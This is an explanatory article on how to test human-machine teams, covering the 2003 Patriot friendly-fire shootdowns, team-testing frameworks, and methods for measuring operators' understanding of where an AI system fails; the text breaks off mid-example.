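# Testing human-machine teams: how to measure operators' understanding, trust and skill over time

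## What is a human-machine team, and why is testing the machine alone not enough?

A human-machine team is one or more people working with an automated or AI system towards a shared goal. An analyst who searches aerial images with a target-recognition model is part of one, as is an engineer who supervises a coding agent or a soldier whose computer sorts radar tracks into friend and enemy. Testing such a team means measuring how the people and the machine perform together, including what the people understand about the machine, how far they trust it and whether they can still do the job when it fails. The methods for this are less settled than those for testing equipment. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2020) found no agreed set of benchmark metrics, and a later survey, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), still describes understanding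 of the field as fragmented.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery, which defends against air attack with radar and guided missiles, detected it. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

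The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The battery's computer applied the criteria in its program, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. A Tornado beginning its descent with a silent transponder met them. The battery's crew had completed their training and kept to the rules of engagement. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

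Sources differ on how long the operators could have waited. The Board put the time for the decision at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds. Perhaps the two measure from different moments. Either way, an operator had no time to work out from scratch what a false alarm looks like.

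The accident had other causes too. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked one set of IFF codes, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. A more sceptical crew would have faced the same problems, but they made the outcome depend more on how the crew treated a label on a screen.

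In a second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a tactical ballistic missile, and a third airman died. The same system did very well against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot units engaged all nine and, on a conservative count, succeeded against eight and probably the ninth. A tester who scored only hostile missiles would have given the system a nearly perfect score. Hawley counted 11 engagements by US units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

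The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot system was poorly matched to the conditions it operated in. A largely automatic protocol, with operators who trust the software, suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, enough for even very rare errors to occur. If each sighting had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a wrongful engagement (an invented figure), two million sightings would produce two wrongful engagements on average.

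According to Hawley, a series of earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic was prone to misclassify tracks. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption. Over 25 years, the crew's job had changed from working the system by hand to supervising its automation, yet evaluators still examined controls, displays and questionnaires as if crews worked it by hand. Test planners filed soldier performance under "supportability" rather than system performance. Hawley writes with hindsight, from inside the Army's human-factors programme, and his account cannot prove that a better test would have saved three lives.

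### Tools and teammates

People and machines form a team when they pursue the same goal, affect the same situation and coordinate their actions. This working definition comes from *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that does research for the US government. A machine that serves as a tool doesn't meet the definition, because it handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction before it acts, and completes only the functions that someone assigns to it.

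IDA's researchers give the example of a search for survivors in a collapsed building. An autonomous drone flies overhead and alerts a robot on the ground when it finds someone. The robot pulls the survivor from the rubble and brings them to a human medic. The drone's software chooses where to search, the robot acts on the drone's alert, and the order in which casualties arrive affects what the medic does next. If the medic instead steered the drone by hand and watched its camera feed, the drone would be a tool, and a tester could learn most of what matters from the quality of the camera, the handling of the aircraft and the medic's skill with the controls. The researchers also don't count a person and a machine as a team if they share a mission but search different sections of a zone without coordinating.

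The added difficulty comes from the interactions between team members. A machine teammate may direct communications, set its own tasks or implicitly set tasks for a person, as the drone does whenever its alert sends another patient to the medic. The people who depend on the machine may be unable to tell how it represents the situation.

The border between tool and teammate is blurred. *Topological Modeling of Human-Machine Teams* (Lillard, Wilkins and colleagues, 2022), also from IDA, requires only at least one human and at least one machine working collaboratively towards common objectives. A target-recognition model that draws boxes around vehicles has no goal in any rich sense, so a strict reading of the 2021 conditions would make it a tool, but its boxes can steer where the analyst looks. Patriot is also hard to place. Wojton and colleagues write that the human-machine teams now in development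 have never undergone test and evaluation, but the Army had been testing Patriot for decades, and it looks much like a team, since its computer classified tracks while a crew decided whether to fire. It is more useful for a tester to ask whether the machine's behaviour changes what the person does, and whether the person's behaviour changes what the machine does. If so, testing each separately will miss those effects.

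### Operators, trust and reliance

The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can overrule the system during the task. Operators act on a mental model, an internal picture of how the system behaves that they use to predict what it will do. According to Hawley, Patriot's users believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with ballistic or anti-radiation missiles. Their mental model was wrong about a failure mode, a particular way the system goes wrong and the conditions that cause it. A test can estimate a mental model only imperfectly, as Wojton and colleagues concede, because testers have to infer it from what people say and do.

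Trust is an operator's attitude that the system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or leaving the task to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A crew member who doubts a classification may fire anyway because there is no time to check, and one who fully trusts the computer may hold back because a standing order requires a second confirmation. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what operators accepted and refused.

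Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and the system's actual performance in the current conditions. It can be lost when conditions change, even if the software and the crew stay the same. A crew's readiness to fire based on the computer's output might be well calibrated during a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby. The same readiness was badly calibrated over Kuwait, where friendly aircraft were returning and at least one transponder was not working.

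Test organisations distinguish developmental testing, which looks for faults during design, from operational testing, which puts representative users in realistic conditions to judge whether a system is fit for use. For a system like Patriot, a developmental test might replay recorded radar tracks through the classification software and count the errors. An operational test might have a crew defend a site while friendly aircraft return to base, some without a working transponder. The replay can show that the software mistakes a descending aircraft for a missile, but testers need the exercise to find out whether the crew catches the mistake.

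### How a successful mission can hide a weak team

IDA's framework sorts measures into three classes. Capability is what the team brings into the test, interaction is how its members work together during it, and performance is what results. At the collapsed building, capability would cover whether the robot can lift an adult and whether the medic understands the drone's alerts. Interaction would cover whether those alerts reach the robot in time and whether the medic can divert the robot to a worse casualty. Performance would be how many survivors reach treatment and how soon. Wojton and colleagues apply the classes to the whole team and to the human and the machine separately. They want the human and machine measures to correspond, so a tester who assesses the person's attention and judgement should also assess the machine's information processing and decision algorithms.

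They think testers neglect the interaction class, which is also the hardest to score. One example is intervention, the extent to which teammates step into each other's work. Earlier research they cite found that intervention improves performance up to a point, by correcting errors, and then harms it. A count of how often an operator overruled the machine therefore means little unless the tester also knows how often the machine was wrong.

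Two crews can achieve the same mission outcome while using a machine differently. Suppose each crew judges 100 radar tracks as hostile or friendly with the help of a classifier that is right on 96 of them. Crew A accepts every output and scores 96. Crew B overrules the classifier on all four of its errors, but also on four tracks it had classified correctly, so it scores 96 as well.

Then the conditions change, and the classifier is right on only 70 tracks in 100. Crew A still accepts everything and scores 70. Suppose Crew B still catches every error, now 30 of them, and wrongly overrules about the same share of correct outputs as before, roughly three in 70. It scores 97. The difference in behavior behind this 27-point gap was already visible in the first test's record of which outputs each crew overruled, but not in the total scores. Real operators are unlikely to keep such steady rates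 when the machine gets worse, which is a reason to run the second test rather than just calculate the result.

Wojton and colleagues point out that the human or the machine may perform poorly without harming the team's result, because the other compensates or the task is undemanding. One way to expose such weaknesses is to disturb the team deliberately. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method, tried in simulation, of measuring the human and machine components before, during and after a disturbance to see how they depend on each other. The report calls such work promising but says the methods still need validation.

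IDA's framework is a list of dozens of measures, drawn from prior research, that can help testers decide what to examine. IDA's researchers say that it shows whether a team is effective in general, not just during the task that the testers observed, but a list of measures can't show that. Defining the measures doesn't establish which ones predict performance on a task that nobody has observed yet, so testers need evidence to find out.

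### Predicting the team from its parts

In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) found in a simulation that a team's results don't always fall between those of the human alone and the machine alone. Testing the human and the machine separately would be cheaper than testing the team, but testers can't rely on those two results as bounds on the team's.

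A human-machine team's "architecture" is how the system divides the work between human and AI, and what relationship it sets up between them. For example, when a car drifts out of its lane, the software can sound a warning and leave the steering to the driver, or it can steer the car back itself. The driver's role is quite different in each case, even though the function is the same. Policies that call for human control rarely go into such detail. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act both call for human oversight, but neither examines how AI shapes the decisions of the people who work with it, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*.

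In the simulation an unmanned ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of which are mined. A drone scans the road ahead. Either a human or an AI then classifies the road as clear or not clear, and either a human or an AI picks the route. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies greatly with terrain; the human is slower and steadier. The researchers programmed several ways of combining the two:

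- The human and the AI split the classification by terrain, so that each works where it has done better in the past.
- The AI classifies and the human must approve, passing doubtful roads to a human expert. The simulated approver demands less confidence after each correct AI decision and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine, a simple model of trust won and lost.
- The human classifies and the AI overrides, but only when it disagrees and its confidence is higher by a 10% margin.

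They varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of mines and the confidence of human and AI, and recorded travel time, mines hit and classification errors. The mixed arrangements did not fall between the human-only and AI-only cases. Architecture, environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects, but significance alone is weak evidence in a simulation, where enough extra runs will make even a trivial difference significant. The effect of map size is stronger evidence. With mine density and confidence held constant, a larger map greatly changed the relative performance of some architectures, so a tester who had ranked the arrangements on the small map could have picked the wrong one for the large map.

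Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, another presentation of the project, gives numbers for a simpler version. The AI takes one minute to assess a stretch of road, and the human expert takes 30. Driving a stretch takes 20 minutes, and a mine adds 40. In the mixed arrangement, a human checks the AI's stated confidence and sends the stretch to the expert if the AI is doing no better than chance.

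| Arrangement | Average time (minutes) | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 | 0.26 |
| Human and AI together | 101.8 | 0 |
| Humans alone | 212 | 0 |

Here the combination's time lies between the other two, so these figures do not illustrate the later finding. They do show that the average of the extremes can be a poor guide. The midpoint would be about 144 minutes and 0.13 mines, and the combination does better on both measures because a few well-chosen referrals to the expert remove the danger and add only a modest amount of time. The figures are not firm, however, because the same presentation elsewhere gives 137 minutes for humans alone. That would lower the midpoint to about 106 minutes, only slightly above the combination's time.

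The larger limitation is that these studies simulate the humans as rules with a speed, an accuracy and a trust threshold, and the results follow from those rules. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, therefore presents the simulation as a way to choose which arrangements are worth testing with real operators. It also reports that some architectures were sensitive to changes in trust between human and AI. Testers need to measure the trust threshold for those architectures, because a wrong guess will give them the wrong answer about the team.

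Real operators complicate a test if they lack the necessary skill, as the Army found when it tested its improvements to Patriot. It had rewritten software and added a coordination centre to give the people making firing decisions a fuller picture of the airspace. Hawley and his colleagues watched the crews train for the operational test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and served as human-factors evaluators during the test. Friendly-fire engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, were still frequent. But the crews had finished training without reaching the required level of performance, so a bad result could have come from the software, the new command arrangement or the crews' lack of skill. Hawley argues that no later statistical analysis can separate these causes when crews start a test without the necessary skill, and that testers should verify before the first trial that operators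 have the competence the trials demand.

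## How can a test show whether operators know what the system will do and where it fails?

To test whether operators know where a system fails, testers first need a list of its failure modes and the conditions that cause each one, to use as an answer key. If an analyst expects a target-recognition model to miss a vehicle in the next image, a tester without this key can record the expectation but can't mark it right or wrong.

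### Building the answer key

The list draws on model tests and hazard analysis. In a model test, testers run the system on cases with known answers and sort its errors by condition, such as light, terrain or camera angle, to measure how often a failure occurs. In a hazard analysis, engineers go through the design and ask what could go wrong at each step and what would follow. This can reveal failures that the test cases never triggered.

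*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a hazard analysis for human-machine teams that starts from a diagram of what the person and the machine each do. Analysts mark every point where one passes information to the other. At each point they ask how often the output is acceptable, whether the errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and how much a small change in the input affects the output. They also ask how the system reports its confidence and whether its performance declines gradually at the edge of its intended conditions. They then restate each general failure in terms of the task and trace its causes and effects through the diagram.

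The example is an imaginary assistant that advises air traffic controllers where to fit an extra aircraft into the landing sequence. Here, "unstable output" means that the recommended sequence changes frequently, and "not understandable in time" means that the controller takes too long to work out the recommendation. A controller who has met this failure several times may start to ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding it. Tests of the model's accuracy would not reveal this failure, because the recommended sequence could be correct.

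No answer key lists every way a system can fail. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change their outputs. An operator may therefore name a real failure mode that is missing from the key, and testers should check such an answer against the system before they mark it wrong. Each key also needs a version number because, as the guidebook warns, configurations change rapidly.

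A useful key records what the operator would see and what the operator should do, as in these invented entries for a target-recognition model that combines colour and infrared images:

| What the model does | Conditions | Is it right? | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes a vehicle in plain view | Daylight, open ground | Yes | Accept |
| Leaves out a vehicle in plain view | Camera angle below 20 degrees | No | Search the image by eye |
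| Boxes what looks like bare ground | Warm rock, soon after sunset | No | Check the infrared image, then reject |
| Boxes what looks like bare ground | Vehicle under a camouflage net | Yes | Check the infrared image, then accept |

### Failures and correct surprises

The cases in the last two rows of the table look the same in the colour image. In both, the analyst sees a box with nothing visible inside it, which may be an error or a valuable detection of something the colour image does not show. Operators therefore have to distinguish expected behaviour, failure, and behaviour that is surprising but correct.

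The last of these is a practical problem for pilots who supervise collaborative combat aircraft, the autonomous wingmen the US Air Force is developing. One of the programme's test pilots, writing in War on the Rocks, calls it behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". Aircrews have learned to treat a surprise as a malfunction and correct it, but designers build these aircraft to find solutions the operator may not anticipate. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, for example, a human would adjust the route, while the software may cut the corner to cover more ground.

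The pilot also describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The task was to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a defined area, so the software had to choose which way to turn. When the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, the pilot commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. Overriding made sense there because it had little downside and a wrong guess could have been fatal. In combat, an operator who overrides every surprise may cancel the manoeuvre that would have saved the fighter. This is one pilot's account, written to argue for a new Air Force manual, and testers can't use it to estimate how often surprises turn out to be correct.

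A test of whether operators know where a system fails must include surprising outputs that are correct as well as surprising failures, and testers must score the two separately. Suppose an operator reviews 20 surprising outputs, of which 10 are failures and 10 are correct (invented figures). An operator who rejects all 20 gets full marks if the tester counts only caught failures, but has also rejected ten good outputs and shown no ability to tell the two apart. One way to find correct surprises is to ask a different group of experienced operators to predict the system's outputs, then keep the correct ones that most of the group failed to predict.

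### Mental models and boundary awareness

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) has published a set of AI test frameworks, including one on human-systems integration, the fit between a system and the people who use it. Two things to measure under that heading are the operator's mental model and boundary awareness. Boundary awareness is knowing the conditions beyond which the system stops being dependable.

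Knowing what a system will do overlaps with knowing where it fails. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, counts an understanding of the system's limits and boundary conditions as part of what a good mental model provides. The two still need separate tests, because an operator can know the system's ordinary behaviour well and its limits badly. Suppose an analyst correctly predicts a model's output on 95 of 100 clear daylight images, but the model fails mostly at low camera angles. The test shows that the analyst understands how the model handles clear daylight images, but it does not show whether the analyst knows where the model fails.

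Testers can check an operator's mental model by sampling cases from across normal use and asking what the system will do with each one and why. To test boundary awareness, they can move one condition towards the limit in steps and ask at each step whether the system is still dependable. Suppose model tests show that detection becomes unacceptable below a camera angle of 20 degrees. An analyst who stops relying on the model at 35 degrees wastes good outputs between 20 and 35, while one who relies on it down to 10 degrees accepts bad outputs between 10 and 20. Testers can report both the size and the direction of the gap between the operator's limit and the measured one, since the two errors have different consequences.

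### Predicting the next output

Much of the research on testing mental models comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make systems' decisions understandable to their users. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes about a dozen methods, with their strengths and weaknesses. Among the quickest is prediction, in which the tester shows the operator a case, asks them to predict the system's output, and compares the prediction with the actual output. Hoffman and colleagues advise testers to ask for a confidence rating and a reason as well.

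Researchers call this task forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) pairs it with counterfactual simulation, in which the user changes one input to change the system's output. The analyst with the camouflage net, for example, might have to say what would make the model remove its box. This second question is useful because an operator can learn which outputs usually go with which images without learning what produces those outputs.

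Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found signs of this. They had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI would sort time-series plots into two classes. Highlighting on each plot was meant to show which stretch the AI had used. After 20 training trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback. The data were synthetic, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. For some groups, the researchers made the highlighting less accurate, reducing its overlap with the true stretch from 100% to 85, 70 or 55%.

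Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. How the scores fell matters more to a tester. Poorer highlighting reduced the number of people who predicted accurately instead of lowering everyone's score a little, and even with perfect highlighting only some participants did well. A group average would hide this split, because a squadron in which half the operators predict perfectly and half guess between two outcomes would still average 75%.

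Some participants in the study also predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but the same thing could happen in the field. An analyst might notice that the model misses vehicles in images from one aircraft without realizing that the cause is the aircraft's low altitude. The analyst's predictions would be accurate until a different aircraft flew low.

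Right-or-wrong scoring has its own problem when the system has many options. An operator who predicts the system's second choice has understood more than one who predicts a choice that the system would never make, yet both score zero. To separate the two, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, used a score that three of them had helped to devise in earlier work:

Loss in value = the system's rating of the action it chose − its rating of the action the operator predicted

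If the system rates its chosen move at 0.60 and the operator predicted a move that it rates at 0.58, the loss is only 0.02. A predicted move with a rating of 0.10 would give a loss of 0.50. (These ratings are invented.)

Hamid and colleagues tried the score on 69 people who predicted the moves of an AI in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. One group saw the original explanations of the AI's play and the other saw a revised set. The groups appeared to differ on only one of 17 predictions when answers were scored as right or wrong, but on six when they were scored by loss in value. The researchers identified these six by looking at plots, so some may be due to chance. Participants' comments helped to explain the pattern. The revised explanations listed the AI's top five moves from the previous turn, and participants relied on the list even after the latest move had made it obsolete.

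The score works only if testers can see how the system rates its options. Like all forward simulation, it also measures agreement with the system, not whether the system is right. An analyst who mistakes warm rocks for vehicles, as the model does, would predict its boxes very well without recognizing any of the false ones as errors. Hoffman and colleagues caution against assuming that anyone who can predict an AI must have a good mental model of it.

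### Predicting success and failure

To find out whether operators know where the system fails, testers can show them the input and conditions for a set of cases, including known failures, and ask whether the system will get each one right. The operator answers before seeing the output, and the tester gives no feedback until the end because it would teach the operator where the system fails. Asking after the operator has seen the output is also worthwhile, but it tests whether people can spot an error rather than anticipate one.

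Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting hits, misses and false alarms as well as correct answers, for both typical and unusual cases. A hit here is a failure that the operator foresaw, and a false alarm is a success that the operator expected to be a failure. In an invented example, three operators each judge the same 100 cases, and the system fails on 20 of them:

| Operator | Failures foreseen (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Correct predictions (of 100) | d-prime |
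|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80 | None |
| B | 14 | 16 | 78 | 1.37 |
| C | 18 | 37 | 61 | 1.38 |

Ranking operators by accuracy can place one who predicts none of the system's failures above one who predicts most of them. Operator A predicts success every time and scores 80%, the highest accuracy in the table, because the system succeeds on 80 of the 100 cases. Operator B correctly predicts 14 failures and 64 successes, and scores 78%.

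A measure called d-prime avoids this. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their general readiness to raise an alarm:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Operator B's hit rate is 14 out of 20, or 0.70, and z(0.70) is 0.524. The false-alarm rate is 16 out of 80, or 0.20, and z(0.20) is −0.842. D-prime is the difference, 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.366, or about 1.37. An operator whose warnings are unrelated to the failures has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d-prime of zero.

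Operator A's two rates are also equal, but both are zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formula gives no number. Analysts often avoid this by adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total numbers of failures and successes. With 20 failures and 80 successes, that would give Operator A a d-prime of about 0.52, even though Operator A has no knowledge at all. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts, which show what Operator A did.

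Operator C knows about as much as Operator B but warns more readily, which alone makes C's accuracy 17 points lower. Whether that readiness is a fault depends on how long checks and repairs take. If an operator who predicts a failure spends one minute on a check that always prevents the damage, and an unforeseen failure takes 30 minutes to repair, Operator A loses 600 minutes. B makes 30 checks and misses six failures, losing 210 minutes. C makes 55 checks and misses two failures, losing 115 minutes, the least of the three despite having the lowest accuracy.

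Accuracy also depends on the failure rate. Suppose the system improves, so that it fails on 50 cases in 1,000, and Operator B keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates. B now foresees 35 failures and raises 190 false alarms, for an accuracy of 79.5%, while Operator A, who predicts no failures, scores 95%. B's d-prime has not changed, but B's warnings are less useful because only about one in six now precedes a real failure, compared with nearly half before. A test therefore needs to report both d-prime and the share of warnings that precede a real failure.

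The formula makes the simplifying assumption that an operator's sense of danger varies in the same bell-shaped way for failures and successes. Its scores are also unstable in small tests, so the number of staged failures matters. One more foreseen failure would raise Operator B's score from 1.37 to 1.52. The formula doesn't supply a pass mark either. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measure from the threshold that makes a result acceptable, and write that thresholds come from policy.

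### Naming the failure and the remedy

An operator can correctly predict a failure just because the case looks difficult. To check for this, testers can ask which failure mode the operator expects, what triggers it and how to respond.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, built such a test into a pilot study in which 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it made implausible errors, such as predicting higher demand in high winds. They then trained a second model on the full data and used the places where the two models disagreed most as the answer key. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw graphs of how each factor affected its predictions. They then made predictions on new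 cases and answered multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong.

Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They chose the correct region of error about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among six options. If they either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it for about one question in five. They scored 48% on the questions about how the model behaved, compared with 20% for guessing.

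People can outperform a model without being able to say where it is weak. They already know that few people cycle in a gale, so they can correct an odd prediction without having learned anything about the model. Kruschel and colleagues added the questions because good predictions may reflect either common sense or knowledge of the model. Testers of a radar classifier or a coding agent face the same problem when the operators are experts. The pilot was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had told participants that the model was imperfect. The method also requires a better model to compare against, which testers of a new system may not have.

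Scoring the remedy is less settled. Hoffman and colleagues include "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" among the questions that lead people to seek an explanation, but none of the methods they list specifically tests whether people know the answer. One workable approach is to give one point each for the failure mode, its conditions and the remedy, and to report the three separately. An analyst who says "it misses vehicles when the camera is low, so I'd search by eye" earns all three. One who says "it's bad at low angles, so I'd turn up the contrast" knows when the system fails but not what to do about it. Operators should answer in their own words before seeing any options, because the options would reveal which failures exist. A full score doesn't show that operators can carry out the remedy in time.

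### Explaining the system back

In a teach-back task, the operator explains the system to the tester in their own words. The tester breaks the explanation into simple statements and compares them with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with a car's cruise control. The expert's explanation contains ten concepts, such as car speed, and six statements that connect them, such as "the control unit calculates car speed". The share of these concepts and statements that also appears in the operator's explanation indicates how complete the operator's understanding is.

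An operator's explanation can be nearly complete by this measure and still leave out the dangers. A driver could give five of the six statements about how cruise control works and never mention the danger of wet roads. Testers who care about failures need to include them in the expert's explanation and ask operators about them. One of Hoffman and colleagues' sample questions asks whether the user can imagine circumstances in which the system would produce wrong answers or bad decisions.

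People also leave out things they know but can't put into words, and fluent speakers can sound as if they understand more than they do. A diagram helps with the first problem. The operator draws the parts of the system and the links between them, including causal links, and the tester scores the drawing the same way as the spoken explanation. Diagrams take longer, and skill at drawing them may affect the result.

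Card sorting is a simpler method. The tester writes concepts or cases on cards, and the operator groups those that belong together. If an analyst sorts images by terrain when the model's errors depend on camera angle, the analyst's understanding of the model is based on the wrong condition. However, the groups show only which things the operator considers similar, not what they believe about cause and effect.

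Another option is the glitch detector task, in which the tester gives the operator an explanation that contains mistakes and asks the operator to find them. "The model works equally well at every camera angle" would be a good mistake to plant. Testers have to think of the mistakes in advance, so the task can't reveal a misunderstanding they didn't anticipate. People are also good at explaining away evidence against a simple picture they like.

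These methods can give conflicting results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not predict the system's behavior better, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. They recommend using more than one method. The prediction test should usually come before the teach-back, because explaining a system helps people learn it and may raise their prediction scores.

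### Freezing the simulation

All these methods take the operator away from the task. An operator may know that a silent transponder can make a friendly aircraft look like a missile, yet fail to notice on a busy night that track seven's transponder is silent. Knowledge of the present moment is called situation awareness. Mica Endsley's account of it, the most widely used, divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

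Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures how well an operator understands the current situation in a simulator. The simulation stops at random moments, the screens go blank, and the operator answers questions about the situation. The score is the share of correct answers. Beforehand, testers have to interview experts to find out what an operator in that role needs to know, because questions about irrelevant details would measure only memory.

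A SAGAT test of a Patriot crew could ask about the computer as well as the airspace. To test perception, the tester might ask which tracks have not answered the identification query. To test understanding, they might ask which of the tracks labelled as missiles could be friendly aircraft. To test projection, they might ask how the computer will label a track if it levels off. The last two questions connect the crew's knowledge of a failure mode to the current situation, while an interview after the mission has to rely on the crew's memory of that situation.

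*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) compares SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the simulation running. In SPAM, the operator receives a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it at a quiet moment. The tester records how long a correct answer takes. According to the meta-analyses the paper cites, both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well.

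They also describe an experiment by Endsley in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. An operator's ordinary actions might not reveal this, because while the automation is working, operators sit and watch whether they are following the situation closely or have lost track of it.

SAGAT can underrate operators who remember little but know exactly where to look, because it blanks the screen they rely on. Frequent questions may also prompt operators to watch things they would otherwise neglect. The interruptions destroy the realism that operational testing depends on. Green and colleagues therefore suggest running these tests in a simulator, or in a side exercise lasting less than a day, instead of stopping the main trial.

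### Asking operators how well they understand

The easiest method is a questionnaire. On Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, for instance, users rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with statements such as "From the explanation, I know how the [tool] works". Hoffman and colleagues present the scale as a measure of how well people feel they understand, and note that someone can feel satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

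Operators' ratings of their own understanding can differ widely from what objective tests show. Green and colleagues report that the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a popular questionnaire in which operators rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention, predicted mission performance only weakly across several studies. A meta-analysis by Endsley found that SART did not predict scores on objective questions like those in SAGAT. Endsley invented SAGAT, so she was not a neutral judge, but a separate group's meta-analysis found that another self-report scale, which infantry units had used, did not predict mission performance.

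*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which users' ratings fell after they took a test of their mental models. People seem to notice the gaps in their understanding when they have to use it. A tester who asks for ratings before the test will therefore probably get higher ones than a tester who asks afterwards, even if the operators know the same things.

In the time-series experiment, Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of how well they understood the AI were related to how accurately they could predict it only in the group given fully correct explanations, and not in the groups given flawed ones. This makes it hard to rely on ratings in place of a test, because operators in the field usually cannot check whether an explanation is correct, and neither can a tester who has only their ratings.

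Ratings are more useful when operators attach them to single predictions, because the tester can then check each one. Suppose an analyst says "90% sure" about 40 predictions and gets 28 (70%) right. The analyst is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 10 of the 12 errors involve low camera angles, the tester also knows that the analyst needs to learn how the system behaves at those angles.

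## Does better understanding of the system lead to better team performance?

Testing operators' understanding is most useful if those who know a system's failure modes work better with it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier research in which people with more accurate perceptions of an AI tended to get better team results. But knowing that an output is probably wrong helps only if the operator then uses a better alternative. People used what they had learned to raise their scores when experimenters gave them a reliable alternative, but spotting more of the system's errors did not help people who had no better answer of their own.

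### Learning when an assistant is wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people could learn an AI's "error boundary", the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants on a simulated assembly line decided whether each object was defective. An AI called Marvin made a recommendation, which they could accept or override by pressing a "compute" button that gave the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants weren't meant to learn the inspection task and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

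With these payoffs, accepting makes sense only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right, because at 80% the average gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the average loss (0.2 × 16 cents). Suppose, for illustration, that Marvin is right on 80 objects out of 100. A participant who accepts everything gains 320 cents and loses 320, ending with nothing, as does one who computes everything. A participant who never overrides a correct recommendation earns 160 cents by recognising half of Marvin's errors and 320 by recognising all of them.

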